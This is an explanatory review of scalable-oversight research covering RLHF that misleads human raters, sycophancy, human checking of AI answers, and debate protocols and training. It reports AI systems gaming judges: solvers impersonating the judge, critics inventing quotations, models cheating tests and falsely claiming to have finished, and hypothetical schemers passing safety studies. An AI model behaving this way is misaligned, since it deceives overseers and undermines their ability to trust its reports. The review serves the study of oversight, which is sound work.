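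The critique undermines the claim that RLHF has this effect by default, but it does not affect the measurements on people, who had the whole passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the policy's training. The original policy mostly could not find the right answer, so it could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively, whereas the policy in the repaired version could earn reward by being right. As with Zhou's language-model judges, a policy that is often wrong has the most opportunities to win undeserved approval. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks on which neither the policy nor the judge can easily establish the truth, and the faulty set-up may resemble those tasks more than the repaired one does in that respect.

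The new evidence is also incomplete. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They did not rerun the setting in which readers' errors rose to 58.5%, although its reward model had the same defect. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

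### Approval for agreeing

People can also reward a policy for telling them what they already believe. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns such a bias into behaviour. What matters is whether, among the original policy's answers, those that endorse the user's stated belief receive a higher average reward than the others. If p is the share of answers that endorse it, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty, the share changes at first by about

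p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing) / λ.

If the original policy endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, the gap in reward is 0.5 and λ is 1, training raises that rate to about 40%. A weaker penalty raises it further. A small average gap in the learned reward is enough to cause this increase, so raters need not prefer flattery strongly, or even notice that they prefer it.

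Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy from the same analysis. They subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers that is just large enough to stop agreement from rising. This keeps the trained policy as close as possible to what it would have been without the penalty. The method requires a reliable way to recognise agreement, and it corrects only a bias that developers already know about.

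Preferences can also favour vague answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, evasive wording became 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric 6.1%. Unverified claims and true but misleading statements increased by less. These figures measure the model's language and how satisfactory its answers seemed, not whether readers formed false beliefs.

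### Checking that increases trust in wrong answers

In an influential 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. This gave reason for optimism about people working with a model they could not fully trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to see how people had used the model. On general-knowledge questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who asked it nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

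That strategy can score higher than either partner alone without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows. The pair then scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. But the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the other questions, and once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear on questions about long stories, where people had too little time to know the answers themselves.

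Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 British freelancers. Each received 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated which answer was right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and gave a second estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a third. Half of them also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written for that question.

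People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. They would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-4's answer every time. Looking for evidence did help somewhat, because people's confidence in the model's answer rose less when the answer was wrong. But on average, participants still trusted wrong answers more after 20 minutes of searching than they had before. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer", although Option B was correct.

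Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Lack of expertise may also explain part of it, because a person who cannot recognise a contradiction in a legal source will not find one. Domain experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The model was also old and had not been trained to persuade these people. A policy trained against such reviewers would have learned which wrong answers they fail to catch even after searching for evidence.

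### Pictures altered to fool machines

Taken literally, Dai's comparison with image classifiers raises the question of whether the altered pictures that fool networks also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures so that ten networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They could not search for people's weaknesses directly, so they relied on attacks' tendency to transfer from one system to another. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of its 255 steps, which is four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and had to choose between the two animals.

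For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. This degrades the image about as much but hardly affects networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% interval) on the attacked pictures than on those with the flipped alteration. Some of that difference may have come from the alteration covering up important parts of the picture. Another group, who could look at cats and dogs for as long as they liked, still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the comparison pictures.

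Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller alterations, between 2 and 16 steps, with no time limit. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In the most careful version, the photograph showed something else, and the two alterations pushed networks towards different wrong labels. People's choices matched what networks would have chosen more often than expected by chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

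These effects are real but very small. At the smallest alteration, people's answers matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers of a network not used to make the pictures matched it 85.3% of the time. The question was also odd, because neither photograph showed a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a picture showed, people made few mistakes even at the largest alteration.

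Earlier results were less favourable to the comparison. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) examined a claim that people can guess how networks will label strange synthetic images. Agreement between people and networks fell to nearly chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers, and much of what remained seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. They used a different kind of image from the later work, so the two findings are compatible.

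This evidence is mostly reassuring for a developer who relies on human judges, because people resist an attack that defeats almost any ordinary classifier. However, the pictures were optimised against networks rather than people. They still shifted people's judgements slightly in the intended direction, which suggests that people and networks share some sensitivities. A policy trained on human approval gets feedback from people themselves, so it could optimise against them directly. The reading and programming experiments found far larger effects with text.

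### Errors that reviewers miss together

Some AI developers hope to hand much of alignment research to AI agents, with people reviewing the results. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe. They assume that no agent is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The risk comes from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how far a result from a small model applies to a much more capable one.

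If people reward agents for research that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people do not notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and they may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

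People may combine results badly even if each result is sound within its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten studies each test a model for scheming, and the model has a 50% chance of being a schemer. An honest model always passes, while a schemer passes half the time if the study's method works and always if it doesn't. Each method has a 10% chance of being useless. If the methods fail independently and the model passes all ten studies, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.25%. If all ten studies rest on the same assumption, so that the methods all work or all fail together, the chance is about 9%. A reviewer who checked each study perfectly but wrongly assumed that the methods fail independently could therefore underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than thirty.

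Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to share assumptions of this kind. Reviewers also share biases, and language-model judges make overlapping errors.

The paper's argument is about future systems, and its evidence from current ones is indirect. It cites developers' reports on two 2026 models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. So newer models still misrepresent their work when they cannot succeed. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch now, and the figures do not measure how many get past a reviewer.

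### What time, tools and experience can do

All these experiments restricted people in ways that a careful developer could avoid. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes. The answer key for the same questions came from three to five people reading without a time limit, so people as a group could judge these questions well, but not that quickly. Recchia and colleagues had participants work alone, outside their own fields, on questions that experts could answer. Many of the same errors would have been obvious to a specialist.

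Unlike a frozen judge, people can also learn from an explanation. Go players avoid KataGo's ring trap once someone has shown it to them, and an evaluator who discovers that a policy writes programs to pass simple tests can write harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues mention other ways to improve human judgment, such as selecting and training reviewers, requiring agents to point out their most important decisions, and having experts revise their views in structured rounds. Some proposed protocols tolerate a limited share of human errors, and others restrict what the person sees.

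Careful judging takes a lot of time, though. The reading policy trained on 8,525 questions. Judging one answer to each would take about 430 hours at three minutes per answer and more than 2,800 hours at twenty, and reinforcement learning usually needs many answers per question. Developers can use careful review for a sample of outputs or for a final decision, but most of the training signal will come from quick judgments or from models that imitate them. Twenty minutes of research also made people more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that extra time helps only if they use it to look for reasons to reject an answer. Reviewers who work independently and form their own view before they see the model's would at least start without a bias toward the model's answer. The same precaution helped Zhou's language-model judges, but it helped least on problems they could not solve.

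Scientists are fallible, but they can correct one another's mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing corrects many errors of judgment, but note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, a safety assessment may not be decisively tested until the model is deployed, and if the assessment was wrong, the harm could come before anyone learns from the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose practising on finished research whose results are known but appeared after the agents' training data ended, so that reviewers could find out which errors they had missed before anything depended on their verdict.

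## Debate in theory

Careful human judgment is too slow to supply most of a training signal, so some proposals try to shrink the part of each task that a person has to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks as the winner the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

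"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. The first debater proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would be a huge tree of points and replies, but the judge follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the reply that matters most, and the judge has to settle only the point where the debate stops.

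Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater who gives a false answer has to support it with more false statements, and the opponent can pursue one of these until the argument reaches a claim the judge can check.

### What perfect debaters could show

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^40, which is about a trillion. The judge can test one number but not a trillion. The first debater states the total, along with separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two halves add up to the stated total and that total is false, the total for at least one half must also be false. The opponent picks a half whose total is false, and the first debater has to split it again. After 40 rounds the disputed range contains a single number, so the judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. A debater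 who gave the true total wins, because the opponent has no false total to pick.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their judge H is an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The first debater can win on a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The first debater can win if there is an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, that makes the judge accept. With perfect play and a polynomial number of rounds, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A judge that only checks one AI's proofs can settle questions in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class.

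The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that the judge is always right about the final step. In the prime-counting debate, a dishonest debater can win if the judge is wrong about one of roughly a trillion numbers. Suppose the debater knows a number below 2^40 that is not prime but that the judge would call prime. The debater can state a total that is too high by one and, at every split, put the extra prime in the half that contains this number. The opponent can only follow the false half down to that number, where the judge gives the wrong verdict.

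More efficient protocols do not remove this dependence. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge needs to check only a few places in the debate, and that this number grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This saves much human time, but each verdict depends on very few judgments.

Irving and colleagues also tried debate with a weak judge, a small network that identified handwritten digits from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest player each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they chose by search. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, so debate helped even this judge. However, the search also found where the judge was easiest to fool. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, while the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was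 an 8 or a 9.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests with human debaters and judges, and describes remedies found for several dishonest tactics. In one tactic, a debater makes an ambiguous statement and later chooses whichever meaning is convenient. The remedy, *cross-examination*, saves a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement. The opponent can question this copy, which does not know how the debate continued, and show the judge any inconsistency.

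They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. For example, a very large number may be the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. At least one assertion is false, but identifying it means finding a factor, and for large enough numbers no known method can do that in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. The honest opponent can only guess which range to challenge.

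Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so hard. They were more worried about the physics questions in their tests. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

An honest argument can also be long, and a single error can ruin it. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge hears one debater vouch for each step and the other insist that there must be an error somewhere. If an argument has a thousand steps and one flaw, checking a random step misses the flaw 99.9% of the time. With the honest arguments, the judge also often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the right side.

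Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if debaters have limited computation, one can essentially trust only the conclusions they have enough computation to verify. This reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE, the class in the theorem, to MA, which is roughly the set of questions with a proof short enough to write out and check with some help from random choices. This would exclude much of what experts know. For example, a physicist's long experience may give her good reason to be 90% sure of an answer, but she may be unable to write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

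*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) avoids obfuscation by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For example, an AI defending a change to a large program would have to document why every part of it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

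### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to short debates but changed the opponent's job. A *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims. The opponent, an *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and bets that it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round the judge's verdict settles the bet.

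Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting the other way also gains nothing on average. The estimator can still reject the main claim outright, because it is allowed to state that exactly one of the ten is false. An obfuscated argument therefore no longer helps the debater who makes it, even though nobody has found the flaw.

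For any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward for lying small while using not much more computation than the prover. In the proof, the estimator can consult the prover's own abilities, so the result does not cover a prover that knows things its opponent cannot access. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small. The construction in the proof uses the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. In a 2026 test with small trained models, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) found that the protocol did not produce truthful reasoning.

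An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each favourable study had a 25% chance of being wrong, and the errors always fell so that a quarter were wrong at once, they could overturn the majority every time, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong at once, exactly one step is always wrong and the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

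Without stability, a dishonest estimator could reject a true claim by doubting each part slightly. It could give every step of a 100-step proof a 99% chance of being right and still declare the whole proof false. The prover could then show only that the estimator was off by one percentage point on some step, so the prover's reward would be small.

Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, an opponent who challenged subclaims at random might need about 10^5, or 100,000, debates to hit a single flaw. If ρ is 2, the new protocol needs, ignoring constant factors, on the order of 2^5, or 32, debates to give a useful signal.

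If the prover can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even when the claim is true. This is safe, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because Barnes and Christiano wanted to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check. They also corrected the first version's main theorem, which had defined stability wrongly. The corrected guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so a particular debate can end with the wrong verdict. It still treats the judge's answers in the last round as the truth.

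### A judge who is sometimes wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers how to relax that last assumption. Irving treats debate as a shortcut through a much larger computation that would explore every branch of an argument and consult a person at the end of each. The person is an *oracle*, a source that the computation can query but not inspect. Random mistakes are manageable because the computation can repeat a query. But if the person is systematically wrong, the full computation may give a wrong answer, and a perfect debate would reproduce it.

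Irving's weaker assumption is that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, without anyone knowing which ones. The protocol compensates by giving the critic, the debater who tries to refute the claim, an extra power. The critic chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, subject to

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for a question x drawn from μ.

The critic may mark a fraction of the questions and, if the debate puts a marked question to the person, replace the person's answer with any other. When both sides have unlimited computation, the claim's defender can win only with an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of questions. An argument that depends on one answer will usually fail, because the critic can mark that question, but an argument with several separate supports may survive.

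The list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start, as in cross-examination, and asking the copy whether to mark each question. Developers can test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it does not mark too many. But the copy would have to work out in advance which answers will matter, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard.

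### Which questions the error rate covers

Suppose ε is 1% and a debate puts 20 questions to the person. If the questions were drawn at random from μ and the errors were independent, the chance of no errors would be 0.99^20, or about 82%. But the debaters choose the questions. If μ covers a million equally likely questions, the person may be wrong on 10,000 of them, and skilled debaters could pick all 20 from those. The person would then answer every question in the debate wrongly, even with an error rate of 1% on μ.

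A low error rate on the questions people normally receive is therefore little evidence of a low error rate in debates. Irving contrasts this natural distribution with the *induced* distribution of questions that trained debaters ask the person. If the 1% limit holds on the induced distribution, a debate of 20 questions contains at most 0.2 errors on average, so at most 20% of debates can contain any error, whether or not the errors are independent. This guarantee is limited, because the errors could all fall in 1% of debates, in which the person would answer all 20 questions wrong.

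Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer 99% of those questions correctly. Further training can change the questions, so a measurement from the start of training could go out of date, as a judge's false positive rate did in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

The choice of μ also affects how many answers the critic can overturn. Strange questions have almost no weight in the natural distribution, so a critic with a 1% allowance under that distribution might be able to overturn every answer in a strange debate. It could then correct all of the person's mistakes, but it could also defeat any true claim that depended on those answers.

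Wei Dai raised an extreme version of this problem in the comments. His example replaces the person with an oracle that always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so the critic can overturn every one of them. The defender then loses unless it can settle the question without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was to human judges, but it shows that a small ε can be enough to make a reliable judge useless.

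Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with more time, and can use these to estimate ε if they know μ. Otherwise they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its tasks, then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

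The first option finds only errors that more expertise and time would correct, so it misses any that the experts share. The second option measures how much error the protocol can tolerate before it stops being useful, which may be more or less than people actually make. Irving's reply did not address the case of the program.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that a single rate is too simple a model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. The model allows for errors in the worst possible places, but not for debaters who raise the error rate itself by making the person more tired or more credulous.

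### What the safety case assumes about the judge

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. It considers a somewhat superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

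The safety case makes four main claims: training has taught the AI to play the debate game well, playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small share of cases, continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and a few errors cannot cause a disaster in the setting where the AI is used. The first claim requires evidence that the AI is not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and nobody yet knows how to provide that evidence.

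The second claim depends on the judge. Human time is expensive, so the sketch uses a model that simulates human judgment. This assumes that both the humans' systematic errors and the model's systematic departures from their judgment are limited.

To test human judgment, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with the truth. Good results might not carry over to questions without a known answer. There, developers could look for known biases, such as the one Recchia and colleagues measured, but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, calls for tests of prover-estimator debate with human participants and for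 experiments on how small changes in people's answers affect the outcome.

The main danger they consider for the simulated judge is that the model deliberately misrepresents what people would say. They suggest testing whether it can do this. But policies have fooled reward models and language-model judges that were not deceiving anyone, and a test for deception would not show whether debaters can find the simulated judge's honest mistakes.

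A judge who is right about every final step could still approve a bad argument. A debater might use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but together they do not support the conclusion. A judge who sees only the last step would not notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

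The sketch also has a version of the AI, trained for checking, debate each finished paper several times. The developer uses the paper only if the judge finds in its favour in every debate. As with panels of similar judges, this check adds little if the same false claim fools the judge each time.

The last main claim is that the remaining errors can do only limited harm. Suppose sabotaging a paper takes at least 50 bad actions. An AI that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% would take ten bad actions on average. The sketch assumes that each error could be as harmful as possible, but it also relies on errors not accumulating. An average of ten bad actions per run is much less reassuring if one run in a hundred contains a thousand. Resetting the data centre should make coordination between runs harder, but it does not stop errors from clustering within a run.

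Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a finished system, whereas established safety engineering uses safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can handle correlated evidence, as in their example of ten studies that all rest on one assumption. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that debate handles many pieces of evidence well when a simple operation like addition combines them, but perhaps not otherwise. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can state that several subclaims are likely to fail together, but it first has to detect the assumption they share.

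## Debate in training

The guarantees for debate mostly assume that the judge is right about the final step. Real judges make mistakes, and training rewards both debaters for finding them. A critic might point out errors that a weak judge would have missed, or it might learn to mislead the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of debate from before 2025, which gave mixed results and mostly did not train the debaters. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. But when researchers hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. By 2024, studies had found the same benefit with language-model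 judges, but when these judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer directly. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from the quotations rather than from better checking. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an early study that did train its debaters, found that judges answered reading questions more accurately when debaters had trained to win, but found no such benefit from training consultants to persuade.

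### A critic before a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gave the first evidence that training with a critic can reduce the hacking of a frozen language-model judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition mathematics problems like those of AIME, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises its training. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

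The same policy wrote a solution as the *solver* and argued against it as the *critic*. The critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In both roles, the policy could reason privately before writing. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution.

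To measure how well the verdicts tracked the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepted, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers that it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Plain accuracy can make a useless judge look good. If the policy is right 75% of the time, a judge that accepts nine answers in ten at random gives the correct verdict 70% of the time, but its coefficient is zero.

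Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward kept rising, and the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the verdicts stayed correlated with correctness for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% under true rewards, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. Developers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not lose accuracy when they train too long.

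The two points are also less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the analysis treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate trained more slowly too, at a quarter of the learning rate and with only half of each batch devoted to solutions, so the solver may have had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. But matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggested that both had mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy did not decline after that.

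### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the solutions must have caused the decline in its assessments.

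With a critic, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems, which rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against them.

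Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver fooled this judge quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. This rebuttal had not helped the standard judge, but it brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to the standard judge's with a single critique.

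In the debates behind this result, the critic invented quotations and falsely told the weakened judge that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, which Kenton and colleagues call a tentative positive sign.

Several other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the policy hacked it faster than in the baseline. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy decline more steeply afterward. In preliminary runs, allowing draws or keeping the critic fixed while the solver trained worked no better than having no critic.

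### Without limits, the critic fools the judge

Debate's success in these experiments depended on the word limit. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without one. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training will probably end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

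One reason is that the critic moves second. It can fit its attack to the solution it has just read, whereas the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack. A short word limit may protect the judge from bluster, the critic's easiest form of attack, but it also leaves less room for explanation. A critic can point out an arithmetic slip in a sentence, while a subtle gap in a proof may take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a judge that could not have found it alone. The limit may therefore make the judge more likely to miss the errors that are hardest to see.

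The policy also seems better at recognising errors than at getting a weak judge to recognise them. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solutions and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy.

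Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible regardless of guilt. But the same model plays both solver and critic, so training also rewards bluffing in the model that developers will deploy. In some experiments, reward hacking on coding tasks has spread to other behaviour. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate on traits such as deception to future work.

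In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as solver and critic on easier competition problems, with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language regardless of their merit, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and attack it in the closing statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

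Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because the solver can keep learning as long as right answers get more reward on average than wrong ones. The same is true with a judge that errs at random. Suppose a harsh critic makes the judge reject 70% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.30 for right answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. If the critic wins every time, the solver gains nothing by being right, which may be what happened in the runs without word limits.

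### When a critic helps an untrained judge

A critic must be able to contribute something before training begins. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* without training any of the models. A stronger model wrote a solution, a second copy of that model chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the solver defended its answer with no critic.

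The table includes mathematics results from a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal). The scores are *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
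| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
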